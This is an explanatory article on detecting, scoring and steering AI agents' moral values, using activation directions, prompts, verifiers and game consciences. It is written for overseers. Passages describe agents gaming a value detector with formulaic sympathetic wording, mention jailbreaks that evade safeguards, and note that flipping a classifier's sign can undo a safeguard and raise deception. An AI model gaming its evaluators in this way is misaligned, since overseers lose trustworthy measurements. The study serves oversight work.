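2. **Sample from real logs.** Draw about 400 turns at random, without filtering for moral words. At a 5% rate, these will contain only about 20 moral turns, and if the detector misses 4 of them, its true false negative rate could be anywhere from 6% to 44%. To narrow this range, add turns chosen by the detector's score, including low-scoring ones. Record each turn's chance of selection, so that the analysis can weight the results correctly.
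3. **Collect independent labels.** At least three people should label each turn without seeing the detector's output. Anonymous online workers are a risk, because some use LLMs to answer. Kilov and colleagues cite research by Rilla and colleagues in which LLM-assisted answers made up as many as 45% of survey submissions.
4. **Separate tuning from testing.** Choose the prompt and thresholds on one half of the turns and calculate the scores on the other. Keep each conversation in one half, because its turns resemble one another.
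5. **Use more than one standard.** Score the detector against majority labels, any-annotator labels and a Dawid-Skene estimate that uses only people's labels. If it beats an alternative under one rule and loses under another, report both results. Score each annotator against the others as well, to see how well a person does on the same turns.
6. **Review disagreements in both directions.** Give an expert turns that only the detector flagged, turns that only people flagged, and some on which they agreed. Mix them together and hide who gave which label.
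7. **Check stability.** Reverse the order of the labels in the prompt, add an irrelevant earlier exchange, and run the same turns twice. Count refusals separately. In an extra experiment for *Beyond Human Judgment*, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service rejected about 10% of the Twitter texts for abusive or sexual language. Treating such texts as "not moral" would hide some of the strongest moral language.
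8. **Report the errors behind each score.** Give the false positive and false negative rates for every label, with margins of error calculated by resampling whole conversations. Report them separately for each agent and, where there are enough turns, each topic.
9. **Repeat the test after changes.** A new model behind the agent can change its style, and a new model behind the detector can change its threshold. Either can make the old error rates wrong.

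Labelling the random sample for the clinic's agent would take three people about ten hours in total if each label takes half a minute. The developer could then estimate how often the agent makes moral judgements from those labels alone, and use the detector to find more examples to read.

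## Checking and steering what an agent says

Developers usually describe an agent's values in prose, which a program can't check directly. In *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), for example, Anthropic says it wants its Claude models to be "exceptionally helpful while also being honest, thoughtful, and caring about the world". To test replies against such a description, an overseer has to turn it into a profile, which lists values that a detector can label and gives each one a weight.

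### Scoring a dialogue against a profile

Suppose the clinic wants its appointment agent to be kind above all, then fair, then respectful of the clinic's rules. It could give care a weight of 0.5, fairness 0.3 and authority 0.2. A detector like ValueJudge then gives each reply a stance on each value: +1, −1, or 0 if the reply only mentions the value. The reply's score is the weighted sum of its stances.

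In one conversation, a patient asks about Dana's place on the waiting list, then asks the clinic to waive the fee for an appointment they missed because their daughter was ill, and finally asks about Saturday.

| Agent's reply | Topic | Stances | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't move Dana up. It would be unfair to people who have waited longer." | Waiting list | Fairness +1 | +0.3 |
| "Some patients do call the list unfair to shift workers." | Waiting list | Fairness 0 | 0 |
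| "Your daughter's illness makes no difference. Rules are rules, so you owe the fee." | Missed appointment | Care −1, authority +1 | −0.3 |
| "We can't make allowances for every sick child." | Missed appointment | Care −1 | −0.5 |
| "We open at nine on Saturday." | Opening hours | None | 0 |

The average over all five replies is −0.10. The averages by topic are +0.15 for the waiting list, −0.40 for the missed appointment and 0 for opening hours. With an alarm threshold of −0.25, the conversation as a whole would pass, but the replies about the missed appointment would set off the alarm.

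A detector that recorded only which values came up would mistakenly count both harsh replies as care, because they mention a sick child, and give the missed appointment the highest average of the three topics, at +0.60.

The overseer can set the threshold from past conversations. If staff have time to read 20 of the clinic's 1,000 conversations each week, about 2% of conversations should fall below the threshold. But in a short dialogue, one detector error can prevent an alarm. For example, if the detector missed the stance in "We can't make allowances for every sick child", the average for that topic would rise to −0.15. Averaging each topic over many conversations makes a steady tendency easier to see, and a separate alarm on the worst reply can catch rare but serious cases.

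A score of zero is harder to interpret. If a patient writes that their husband has died and the agent answers with only the opening hours, the agent has rejected no value, so its reply scores the same as a routine answer. The profile covers only what the agent expressed, so it can't show that the agent should have expressed something else.

### Values in Claude's conversations

The largest published checks of this kind start without a profile. For *Values in the Wild*, Anthropic's researchers took 700,000 Claude conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the replies depended more on judgement than on facts. Claude models then listed the values in each conversation, which gave 3,307 distinct values for the assistant. The most common were "helpfulness" (23.4% of conversations), "professionalism" (22.9%) and "transparency" (17.4%).

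Labels this general don't help an overseer much, since they could apply to almost any competent reply. The rare labels were more useful. A few undesirable values, including "dominance" and "amorality", mostly appeared about 0.01% of the time, and they helped the researchers find possible jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

The researchers also labelled how Claude responded to the user's values. It supported them in 42.7% of conversations, acknowledged them neutrally in 9.6%, reframed them in 6.6% and resisted them in 5.4%. In the rest, the user expressed no values. These labels help to separate endorsing a value from discussing it. When users expressed "deception" as a value, Claude tended to express "honesty" and "ethical integrity". When the user expressed a value, Claude expressed the same one in 20.1% of conversations where it was supportive and 1.2% of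 those where it strongly resisted.

Human reviewers accepted 98.8% of the value labels they checked. This figure isn't comparable with the agreement between annotators on the moral corpora, because accepting a plausible label is easier than choosing the same one independently. Using Claude to label Claude's output also risks bias, as the researchers acknowledge, because a model trained to be helpful may be quick to find helpfulness.

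A successor study, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, appeared in July 2026. It covers 309,815 conversations, divided equally among three models and 20 languages. The researchers merged the 3,307 values into 339, had Claude mark each one as present or absent, and looked for values that tend to occur together. After controlling for the task, the topic and the user's values, they found four main axes:

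- deference or caution
- warmth or rigour
- depth or brevity
- candour or execution (a polished, confident answer)

The four axes account for only 15% of the remaining variation between conversations. The differences between models are also small. Sonnet 4.6 leans 0.14 standard deviations towards deference, and Opus 4.7 leans 0.24 towards caution. If the positions are roughly normally distributed, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation only about 61% of the time. But with some 100,000 conversations per model, the sampling error is only about 0.003 standard deviations. The method is therefore well suited to detecting shifts between model versions, which is one of the uses Anthropic proposes, but not to judging a single conversation.

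Claude's responses also varied by language, with the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigour in English and Russian, so two people with the same business plan could come away with different ideas of how good it is. Some of this difference could come from the labelling. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* notes that Sonnet 4.6 assigned the labels, and that Anthropic tested for language bias with 800 translated conversations but couldn't rule it out. It also notes that a conversation can show both depth and brevity, or both candour and execution, so a position on those axes doesn't mean that the opposite values are absent.

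### Values in agent tasks

A profile with weights implies that some values should take priority when they conflict, but ordinary conversations don't test this often. For Agent-ValueBench, Dong and colleagues built 4,335 tasks, each of which puts two values in conflict without saying so. Each task has two reference solutions, one for each value, and a scoring guide derived from them. An LLM judge reads the record of the agent's actions and awards 0, 1 or 2 points for each item in the guide.

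This gives two measures, adherence and priority. Adherence is the weighted share of available points that an agent earns for a value, apparently rescaled from 0 to 10. Priority comes from treating each task as a contest between its two values. The Bradley-Terry model gives each value a strength θ, and value v beats value u with probability θᵥ ÷ (θᵥ + θᵤ). A value with strength 3 would beat one with strength 1 in 75% of tasks.

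The 14 models, most of them from 2025 and early 2026, had similar profiles. Their average adherence was 8.01 for loyalty, 6.35 for care, 6.11 for fairness, 5.25 for authority and 5.04 for purity. Privacy was among the three lowest priorities for every model on an inventory of 14 everyday values. An overseer whose stated values include privacy should probably test for it specifically.

A model's scores can also change with its harness, the software that gives it tools and runs it as an agent. Dong and colleagues ran three models in four harnesses and compared each model's highest and lowest adherence scores for each value. The gap exceeded one point in 74% of cases and two points in 26%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked conformity seventh of the ten Schwartz values in a plain harness and second in OpenClaw, a popular open-source one. A profile measured in one harness is therefore weak evidence about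 the same model in another.

Dong and colleagues then tried to give each of the three models a new order of the five moral foundations, chosen to be far from its usual one. They used either a prompt or a skill, which is a package of instructions that a harness loads. On average, 1.3 of the five foundations ended up in exactly the right place with a prompt, compared with 3.7 with a skill.

The comparison is biased towards skills, because the prompts ran only in the plain harness, while the skill result is the best of three other harnesses for each model. A random order would put one foundation in the right place on average, and the best of three random orders would put about 1.8 there. Skills did far better than that, so the effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The score also ignores partial success, because it counts only exact places. For GPT-5.4, a prompt meant to move care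 to first place moved it from fifth to second, which counted as a failure.

### Training on moral discussions

An early way to steer a chatbot was to train it on conversations about morality. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *MoralDial*, built such conversations from the Moral Integrity Corpus, where each question comes with a chatbot's answer, a rule of thumb and a revised answer. They rearranged these pieces into four kinds of dialogue:

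- **Answering:** the chatbot gives an acceptable answer to the question.
- **Explaining:** the user asks why, and the chatbot replies with the rule.
- **Revising:** the chatbot gives a bad answer, the user objects with the rule, and the chatbot gives the revised answer.
- **Applying:** after an explanation or revision, the user asks a new question that falls under the same rule.

The set has 383,949 training samples. Sun and colleagues used it to train DialoGPT and Blenderbot, two small chatbots of the time, and reported that all four kinds of dialogue contributed.

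To measure progress, Sun and colleagues trained an encoder to classify whether an answer agrees with a rule, disagrees with it or is neutral. Its accuracy was 78.4%, or 72.8% when it didn't see the question. The agreement score is the probability of "agree" minus the probability of "disagree", so an answer with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.7 scores −0.5. To score an answer's safety, they retrieved several widely accepted rules related to it and used the lowest agreement score, so that agreement with four rules couldn't hide a serious breach of a fifth. A chatbot failed the revision test if its answers scored below −0.35 both before and after the user's objection.

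### Steering with a prompt

A prompt can change an agent's values without retraining, which is useful when different users or situations call for different ones. Abbo and Belpaeme (2025), in *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, propose a way to score such prompts. They run a value detector on a dialogue before and after the model adds a reply, and sort the results into four groups:

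| | Value present after the reply | Value absent after the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Present before | Retained (R) | Lost (L) |
| Absent before | Gained (G) | Neutral (N) |

The score for a value is G + R − L − 0.5N, rescaled so that the worst possible result is 0 and the best is 1. With these weights, the rescaled score simplifies to:

(2R + 1.5G) ÷ (2(R + L) + 1.5(G + N))

It is therefore close to the share of dialogues in which the detector finds the value afterwards, except that dialogues that already had the value count slightly more.

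Abbo and Belpaeme tested Wizard-Vicuna-13B-Uncensored, an open model from 2023 without the usual safety training, on 1,000 everyday dialogues. One prompt asked only for a short response, and the other also asked that the response align with a named Schwartz value. With the first prompt, responses retained self-direction in 192 dialogues and gained it in 175, for a score of 0.39. Naming the value raised these counts to 292 and 550 and the score to 0.85. The average score over all ten values rose from 0.57 to 0.83. Conformity's score rose least, from 0.44 to 0.54.

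The result depends heavily on the detector, which had an F1 of only 0.66 on its own test set. Self-direction gained the most, but it was also one of the values the detector handled worst, with 52% accuracy across three classes. The detector's input also included the turn before each reply, so some of the values it found may have come from that turn. Abbo and Belpaeme treated opposing a value the same as not mentioning it, so a prompt that made the agent attack tradition would get the same score as one that made it talk about something unrelated.

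### Choosing among candidate replies

Another option is to generate several replies and let a separate model choose. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents*, use this approach to make simulated people more realistic:

1. A language model, fine-tuned on records of real people's behaviour, proposes several actions or replies for a situation and a value profile.
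2. A verifier, also trained on human behaviour, scores how well each candidate fits the profile in that situation.
3. The agent uses the candidate with the highest score.

The training and test data contain 1.1 million reviews, comments and location check-ins from 15,571 people. The table compares three agents on people who were not in the training data. The last column shows how much the spread of values in the simulated population differed from that in the real population.

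| Agent | Star ratings predicted correctly | Locations predicted correctly | Difference in variance of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted to reason at length about values | 42% | 2% | −41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 43% | 23% | +28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned, with the verifier | 47% | 32% | +1% |

Prompting GPT-4o-mini to reason more made its simulated people more alike and their values more extreme. With little reasoning, the variance was 7% too high, and with the most reasoning it was 41% too low. Steering an agent by asking it to think harder about its values may therefore make it exaggerate them. The fine-tuned agents had an advantage on locations because GPT-4o-mini was not trained on the check-in data.

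The verifier learned what people with certain values actually do, including their lapses. An overseer who wants an agent to follow a profile strictly would need a verifier trained on a different standard.

### Finding a moral direction inside a model

All these methods work on text. A developer with access to a model's internals can also read and change its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) did this for the five moral foundations in 14 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

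To find a direction for care, they gave a model about 200 short scenarios about care and a similar number about breaches of ordinary social norms, such as bad manners. They recorded the activation at the last token of each scenario, h, and took the difference between the two averages:

v = (mean h for care − mean h for social norms) ÷ length of that difference

Dividing by the length makes v a unit vector. The score of a new text is the dot product v · h, which measures how far its activation h lies along v. For example, if each activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 2) for care and (2, −2) for social norms, the difference would be (3, 4), its length would be 5, and v would be (0.6, 0.8). A text with the activation (4, 1) would then score 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.2.

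Yu and colleagues tested the directions on posts from the Reddit corpus. They detected all five foundations in all seven base models, which had been trained only to predict text, so moral categories don't depend on later training to follow instructions. But the separation was modest, between 0.16 and 0.71 standard deviations. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, even 0.71 corresponds to a ROC-AUC of about 0.69, compared with 0.87 for the fine-tuned encoder that Skórski and Landowska tested on Reddit. Yu and colleagues also chose the layer that best separated these same posts, which makes their results look better than they would on new text.

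The directions are therefore weak detectors on their own. They probably can't tell endorsement from rejection either, because they come from scenarios in which someone does wrong. A high care score means a text resembles those scenarios, and "We can't make allowances for every sick child" might resemble them as much as a kind reply does.

### Adding the direction, and its side effects

To steer the model, a developer adds a multiple of the direction to the activation at a chosen layer:

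h′ = h + αv

A positive α strengthens the foundation and a negative one weakens it. A chatbot would repeat this adjustment at every token it generates. Yu and colleagues instead applied it once per question on a moral foundations questionnaire and measured the change in the model's answers. They limited α to 20% of the typical length of an activation at that layer. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the answers moved steadily in the intended direction as α increased.

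That count is less impressive than it sounds, because a combination passed if just one of the model's many layers responded this way. The size of the effect, which is more informative, varied widely. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same push changed the answers on care nearly six times as much as those on authority. Questionnaire answers are also weak evidence about what models say in conversation, because they poorly predict models' choices in dilemmas.

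The experiments exposed several side effects:

- **General ability:** in the 11 models tested, accuracy on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, fell by at most 2.25 percentage points within the 20% limit. At 40%, one model lost 5.2 points.
- **Other values:** a push from authority towards care should also raise universalism and benevolence and lower tradition and conformity, according to moral psychology. It did so in 76% of cases.
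- **Neighbouring foundations:** the models barely separated loyalty from authority, so an attempt to make an agent more loyal may also make it more deferential.

A more selective method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, many of which match a recognisable idea such as "physical suffering". Steering with the ten features closest to a foundation's direction had a stronger effect than steering with the direction itself in 17 of 20 combinations, but it lowered one model's MMLU score by about 3.4 points.

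Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, compared these internal methods with prompts, using Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They tested risk-taking, altruism and creativity, not moral foundations. In one task, agents chose between 50 guaranteed tokens and a 50% chance of a prize of varying size. Unsteered agents switched to the gamble when the prize reached about 125 tokens. Prompting them to be "barely risky" had no effect, but "slightly risky" made them gamble once the prize reached 20 to 25 tokens. By steering with a probe, a direction learned by a simple classifier, the researchers could set the switching point anywhere from about 30 to 200 tokens, with an average error of about 2.

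Prompting did better than steering in another task, where agents listed uses for a brick. Asking them to reason first raised their creativity score by 1.52 points, while steering with sparse features lowered it by 0.23. Fan and colleagues also warn that steering too strongly produces nonsense, and that boosting one feature can activate unrelated ones.

A direction can also be mislabeled. For altruism, Fan and colleagues used a game in which one player offers another a share of 100 tokens, and counted accepting a low offer as altruistic. But an agent that tried only to collect tokens would accept it too. Before steering an agent with a direction called "altruism", a developer should check how the direction affects the agent's choices in situations where generosity and self-interest lead to different ones.

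### When an agent learns the detector's favourite wording

The main objection to steering with a detector is that the agent may learn to satisfy the detector instead of expressing the value. Suppose the clinic's system regenerates each reply until a detector finds care in it. If 10% of candidate replies express care, and the detector finds it in 80% of those and wrongly finds it in 16% of the rest, then only 36% of the replies that reach patients express care.

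Training the agent on the detector's scores would probably make this worse, because the agent would produce more of whatever fools the detector. For example, it might put "I completely understand how hard this must be" before every refusal.

Several of the results above are open to this objection. Sun and colleagues trained their chatbots and their agreement scorer on data from the same corpus, so a chatbot could raise its score by copying the corpus's style. Abbo and Belpaeme's prompt includes the name of the target value, so a model could satisfy the detector by repeating that word. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy stopped improving after a certain number of rounds of inference with the verifier. They compare this to the limits of human decision-making, but it would also fit an agent that increasingly selects outputs the verifier has misjudged.

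When the same activation direction v is used to detect and to steer, adding αv to the activation h raises the detector's score at that layer by exactly α, whatever the model goes on to write. This is because v has length 1, so v · (h + αv) = v · h + α.

The usual solution is to use an evaluator that was not used for steering. In the clinic example, an evaluator with the same error rates but independent mistakes would flag 39% of the replies that passed. Correcting for its error rates gives 36%, the true share. Fan and colleagues took this precaution when measuring creativity. They had five LLMs from different companies score the answers without knowing which method produced them. But in their main test of creativity probes, they used GPT-5 both to label the training examples and to score the results. The rise from about 4.0 to 8.2 in that test may partly reflect what GPT-5 tends to rate as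 creative.

Separate evaluators help only if their mistakes differ. If the clinic's second evaluator also misjudges half of the replies that the first misjudged, it will flag 61%, and the corrected estimate will be 70%, almost twice the true share. LLM judges could plausibly share mistakes, since in the study by Machidon and colleagues they gave much more similar reasons for their moral judgements than people did. Fan and colleagues' five judges ranked answers similarly, with an average correlation of 0.77, but this could be because they were right or because they shared preferences. An encoder trained on human labels, or a judge that uses different values, is more likely to make different mistakes.

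Having people rate a sample of replies provides a check that doesn't depend on another model. If they read 100 of the clinic agent's replies and find care in 36, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points, small enough to show that a detector reporting 100% is wrong. But people miss moral content too, and a warm phrase may mislead them as easily as it misleads a detector. A developer who uses their ratings to choose a prompt is also selecting for high ratings, which can come partly from luck. If 20 prompts are equally good, the one rated highest is the luckiest, so the developer needs a new sample to find out how well it works.

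Dong and colleagues recommend using value evaluations as human-supervised audits and never as direct targets for optimisation. A developer who steers with a detector can't follow this advice fully, because steering needs a target. But the developer can keep one evaluator and regular human ratings out of the steering process, and stop adjusting the agent when the steering detector's score rises but the other scores do not. The raters should see the clinic's records as well as the replies, so they can tell a sympathetic refusal from actual help.

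## Steering what an agent does

Rewriting a reply changes only what an agent writes. To influence what it does, a developer can run a detector on a description of each possible action before the agent chooses one. For the clinic's agent, the descriptions might be "Move Dana to the top of the list" and "Leave the list as it is". Researchers have developed this method mostly in text-based games, where every action already has a description.

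### The artificial conscience

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding it, and games often give rewards without regard to morality. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) annotated the source code of 25 text adventures so that the games report each harmful action and its severity, from 1 to 3. On expert players' routes through the games, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral.

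The agent learns a Q-value for each action, which estimates the reward that will follow from it. To give the agent an "artificial conscience", Hendrycks and colleagues turned each candidate action into a sentence, such as "I steal the lamp." An encoder trained on the ETHICS benchmark scored how immoral the sentence was, and a high score triggered a penalty:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − λ × 1[f(a) > τ]

Here s is the situation, a is the action, f(a) is its immorality score and τ is a threshold. The term 1[f(a) > τ] equals 1 if the score is above the threshold and 0 otherwise. The penalty λ was 10, large enough to ban flagged actions in practice. If stealing the lamp has a Q-value of 6 and asking for it has a Q-value of 4, the penalty lowers the Q-value of stealing to −4, so the agent asks.

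| Agent | Immorality per episode | Game completed |
|---|---|---|
| No conscience | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Conscience | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Conscience with the games' own labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |

The conscience reduced immorality by 39%. (The paper's text also gives 64%, which doesn't match its tables.) When the games' own labels replaced the encoder, immorality almost disappeared with little loss in performance, so the encoder's errors were the main limit. The encoder was only 63.4% accurate on a hard test of moral questions. However, all these agents completed less than 4% of the games. The experts' complete routes had an immorality score of 14.12, so avoiding harm may reduce performance more for an agent that gets further.

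When Hendrycks and colleagues subtracted the encoder's raw score instead of using a threshold, completion fell to 3.08% and immorality was 2.42, probably because small errors in the score affected every choice.

Pan and colleagues used a similar conscience in the MACHIAVELLI benchmark (2023), which contains 134 choose-your-own-adventure games. The benchmark's labels cover 13 kinds of ethical violation, as well as power-seeking and disutility (harm to other characters' well-being). The conscience has a separate penalty for each of the three. Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024) report in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* that the conscience improved the agent's behaviour on ten kinds of violation but made it worse on deception, betrayal and trespassing. They suggest this may be because the ETHICS scenarios used to train the conscience don't clearly mark white lies and omissions as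 wrong.

### Policy shaping at test time

These consciences act during training, so changing the agent's values requires retraining it. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, instead adjust a trained agent's choices while it plays. They tested this on the ten of the MACHIAVELLI benchmark's 30 test games that cover the most kinds of violation. For each game, they trained one agent purely to score points.

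Their detectors are ModernBERT encoders, one for each of 15 attributes: ten violations, four kinds of power-seeking, and disutility. Each detector reads the current scene and one possible action, then scores how likely the action is to have the detector's attribute. The detectors were trained on other games and averaged 88.8% accuracy and 89.6% recall.

The softmax function turns a classifier's scores for the available actions into probabilities that add up to 1. With N attributes, the method averages the results:

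P_attribute(a) = (1/N) × Σᵢ softmax(sᵢ Cᵢ(a))

Cᵢ(a) is the classifier's score for attribute i, and sᵢ is −1 if the agent should avoid that attribute or +1 if it should seek it. The method then mixes these probabilities with the agent's own, which come from applying softmax to its Q-values:

π(a) = (1 − α) × P_agent(a) + α × P_attribute(a)

The weight α runs from 0, where the agent decides alone, to 1, where the classifiers do.

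Suppose the clinic's agent has learned to please whoever is writing to it, so it assigns a probability of 0.8 to moving Dana up the list. An unfairness classifier gives that action a score of 1.1 and gives leaving the list alone a score of −1.1. Reversing the signs and applying softmax gives a probability of 0.1 for moving Dana up and 0.9 for leaving the list alone.

| Action | Agent | Classifier | Mixed with equal weight (α = 0.5) |
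|---|---|---|---|
| Move Dana to the top | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45 |
| Leave the list as it is | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55 |

The fair action is now more likely, but the agent would still move Dana up in 45% of such cases. Mixing with equal weight works like tossing a coin before each action to decide whether the agent or the classifier chooses, so it can't rule anything out. If the agent were certain to move Dana up, the mixed probability would never fall below 0.5. A large penalty would prevent the action whenever the detector flagged it. Multiplying the two sets of probabilities and rescaling them would be a compromise. Here it would give 0.31 for moving Dana up and 0.69 for the fair action, and a very confident classifier could almost rule out an action.

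### Fewer violations, but far fewer points

The table compares the shaped agents with a random player, an agent trained with the MACHIAVELLI conscience, and an "oracle" agent that uses the benchmark's own labels to avoid violations. Points are a percentage of those available, and violations are on a scale where the random player scores 100.

| | Random | Trained for points | Shaped, α = 0.5 | Shaped, α = 1 | Trained with conscience | Oracle |
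|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 12.0 | 29.7 | 15.6 | 11.9 | 27.7 | 13.1 |
| All violations | 100 | 162 | 100 | 95 | 106 | 82 |
| Killing | 100 | 162 | 101 | 50 | 102 | 30 |
| Deception | 100 | 142 | 79 | 65 | 98 | 34 |
| Intending harm | 100 | 172 | 75 | 47 | 114 | 29 |
| Unfairness | 100 | 172 | 100 | 90 | 121 | 23 |

Each shaped or oracle agent was steered to avoid only one attribute. The killing row, for example, shows results for agents steered away from killing, while the row for all violations averages over agents with different attributes to avoid.

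Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their method produces more ethical behaviour than training with a conscience, but the table gives little reason to prefer it on total violations. Equal weighting lowered violations from 162 to 100, but a random player commits as few, and the shaped agent's 15.6 points were not far above random play. The agent trained with a conscience had 105.7 violations and kept 27.7 points, achieving 91% of the reduction for about a seventh of the loss in points. With a lower weight (α = 0.2), the shaped agents had about as many violations as the conscience agent (106.0) but only 19.2 points.

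Shaping did better than the conscience on most of the individual violations it targeted. At equal weight, shaping reduced deception to 79 and intending harm to 75, compared with 98 and 114 for the conscience. A developer who cares about one particular violation may therefore prefer shaping, if the lost points are acceptable.

Much of that loss probably comes from choices that involve no violation. If none of the actions involves killing, the killing classifier should give them similar scores, which softmax turns into similar probabilities. Suppose the clinic's agent gives two harmless appointment times probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Averaging these with 0.5 and 0.5 from the classifier gives 0.7 and 0.3, so the agent picks the worse time three times as often, with no moral benefit.

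This would explain why agents controlled entirely by a classifier scored about the same as random play. It would also explain why the conscience agent's points fell from 27.7 to 18.3 while its violations barely changed, from 105.7 to 104.0, when Mujtaba and colleagues shaped it with a weight of only 0.2. A simple remedy to test would be to mix in the classifier only when it scores at least one action above a threshold, much as the original conscience did.

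The results also rest on only ten games, which differ greatly. The points-only agent's average of 162 for killing has a standard deviation of 190 across games. The reductions in stealing, spying and trespassing were not statistically significant. The paper gives physical harm at equal weight as 85 in one table and 104 in another. Its comparison with LLM agents uses Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023 that scored 12.8 points, so the comparison is weak evidence about current agents.

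### What test-time control offers

The main advantage of shaping is flexibility. Training an agent takes several hours per game, while the same classifiers work in games they were not trained on. A developer can choose a different attribute or weight at any time, which is useful when priorities differ between clinics or between situations within one clinic.

Steering can increase a behaviour as well as reduce it. When Mujtaba and colleagues steered the conscience agent towards deception with a weight of 0.8, its deception score rose from 98 to 162, higher than the score of the agent trained only for points. They see this as a way to correct training that discouraged the wrong behaviour. But anyone who can reverse a classifier's sign can also undo a safeguard, so these settings need to be protected.

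Steering away from one violation can also encourage another. When killing fell, physical harm and stealing tended to fall too, but deception and spying tended to rise. Mujtaba and colleagues attribute this to scenes that offer a lie as a milder alternative to violence. A developer should therefore measure other attributes as well as the target.

Targeting many attributes at once weakens the control, because the method averages their probabilities. Suppose the clinic used ten classifiers and only the unfairness classifier distinguished between the two actions. The other nine would give each action 0.5, so the average for moving Dana up would be (0.1 + 9 × 0.5) ÷ 10 = 0.46. Mixing this equally with the agent's 0.8 gives 0.63, so the unfair action is again more likely. Mujtaba and colleagues tested pairs of attributes with equal weights and note that real applications would often need unequal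 ones.

### What the oracle shows about detector error

The fully shaped agents and the oracle agents both ignore points, so most of the difference between them should come from classifier errors. The killing classifier achieved 71% of the oracle's reduction relative to random play, while the unfairness classifier achieved only 13%. Despite the high average accuracy, the unfairness classifier was 67% accurate, and its F1 of 0.026 implies that only about one in 75 of its flags was correct.

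The average F1 over all 15 classifiers was also low, at 0.24, because violations are rare and false alarms were common. A low F1 matters less for choosing actions than for counting violations. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so a classifier that scores every action too high can still rank them correctly. Only about 11% of the killing classifier's flags were correct, yet giving it full control over actions halved killings compared with random play.

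Even the oracle agents didn't reach zero, because some scenes offer only actions that involve a violation. In such cases, an agent in real use would need another option, such as stopping to ask a person.

### Agents that weigh several values

An agent with several values also needs a way to settle conflicts between them. *On the Quest for an NLP-Driven Framework for Value-Based Decision-Making* (Pina-Zapata and García-Rodríguez, 2025) proposes an agent that works from a written description of each option. A BERT model estimates how much the option promotes or demotes each of the 19 values in Schwartz's refined theory, and the agent combines these estimates with the weight it gives each value.

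The agent also gives weights to groups of values. The weight of a pair is w₁ + w₂ + c × w₁ × w₂, where c is −0.25 for values in the same quarter of the Schwartz circle, +0.25 for values in opposite quarters, and 0 for values in adjacent ones. If power has a weight of 0.4 and achievement 0.5, the pair has a weight of 0.85, which is less than their sum because people who want power usually want achievement too. Power and universalism, with the same individual weights, would have a combined weight of 0.95.

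The Choquet integral applies these weights to the detector's output. Suppose an option promotes power by 0.6 and universalism by 0.2. It promotes both values up to 0.2, which is multiplied by their joint weight of 0.95, and power alone for the remaining 0.4, which is multiplied by power's own weight of 0.4. Leaving out a rescaling of the weights, the option's alignment with the agent is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.35, compared with 0.34 for an ordinary weighted sum. The agent does the same calculation for demoted values and subtracts the result.

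Detector errors can easily outweigh such small refinements. Pina-Zapata and García-Rodríguez simulated voters choosing between Britain's Labour and Conservative parties, each represented by one summary of its ideology. Of 200 agents with left-wing or right-wing profiles, 98% voted in line with their profiles. But the detector found demoted values only in the Conservative text, and this biased agents without a clear ideology towards Labour. Since every agent used the same two sets of detector scores, adding agents couldn't average out this bias.

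Sagar, in *Patronus*, a 2026 student project at TU Delft, gives the Jiminy Cricket agent a separate weight for each of the five moral foundations:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − 10 × Σᵢ wᵢ × (viceᵢ − virtueᵢ)

The vice and virtue terms are 1 if the label applies and 0 otherwise. Sagar based three sets of weights on a survey of American liberals, moderates and conservatives.

| Foundation | Liberal weight | Conservative weight |
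|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.262 | 0.195 |
| Fairness | 0.273 | 0.198 |
| Loyalty | 0.173 | 0.202 |
| Authority | 0.174 | 0.215 |
| Sanctity | 0.118 | 0.190 |

An action labelled as cheating gets a penalty of 2.73 under the liberal profile and 1.98 under the conservative one. Virtues can also offset vices. If the agent hurts someone to protect a friend, and the action is labelled as both harm and loyalty, the liberal profile gives a penalty of 0.89, while the conservative profile gives a bonus of 0.07. A developer who wants to rule out certain harms needs a separate limit for them, because no set of weights in this formula can guarantee that the agent will avoid them.

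In five games, the version with equal weights completed about as much of the game as an agent without a conscience (6.3% and 6.6%) and collected a third as many vice labels for each percent completed. These results overstate what such a detector could do in practice. An LLM labelled the games' annotated events in advance, so the penalty for an action reflected what the action would lead to. Sagar also used the same labels to steer and score the agents.

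Those labels were often wrong. Sagar checked 150 of them and disagreed completely with 19%. In the game *Enchanter*, a warning stops the player from walking into danger, and the LLM labelled this as care. Agents therefore got a bonus for trying to walk into danger. Without that game, the apparent increase in virtuous actions almost disappears.

The profiles had some of the intended effect. The liberal agent, which had the highest weight on care, accumulated the least harm (0.79), followed by the moderate (0.83) and conservative (0.88) agents. But 63.5% of the 767 labels were for harm and only one was for sanctity, so the games barely test most of the other weights.

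### Consequences that the description leaves open

In one MACHIAVELLI scene, a hunter points a rifle at the player, who can choose "I draw my gun and shoot him". Swoboda and Lauwaert note that the shot might kill the hunter or miss. A detector that takes only the action as input has to evaluate it without information about the outcome.

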